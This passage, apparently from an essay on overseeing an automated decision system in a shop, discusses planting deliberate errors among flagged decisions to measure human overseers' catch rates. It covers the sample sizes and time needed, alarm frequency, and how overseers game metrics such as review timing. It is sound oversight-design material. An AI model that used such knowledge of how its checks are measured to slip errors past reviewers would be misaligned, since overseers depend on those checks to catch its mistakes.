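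Planted errors also take a long time to show how well an overseer is doing. To estimate an overseer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, the shop would need around 96 of them. If it slipped five wrong decisions an hour into the 105 flags, the overseer would spend only 30 extra seconds an hour on them in the table, or about two minutes in chat. Collecting 96 would take 19 hours of work, or about two and a half days. That is soon enough to find out that someone needs training, but far too late to notice that they need a break on a bad afternoon. A team of ten could pool its results and learn its overall catch rate within two hours.

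The planted errors might also help the overseer directly. Planting five an hour raises the share of flags that deserve a correction from 15% to 19%, and Bainbridge thought that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. The shop would have to keep planted refusals from reaching customers.

People also change their behavior once they know how they are being measured. An overseer who learns that the shop times their reviews can leave a case open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to catch without reading the cases, as long as they resemble real errors. If the shop always planted £200 refunds, the overseer would soon catch all of those and miss every other error.
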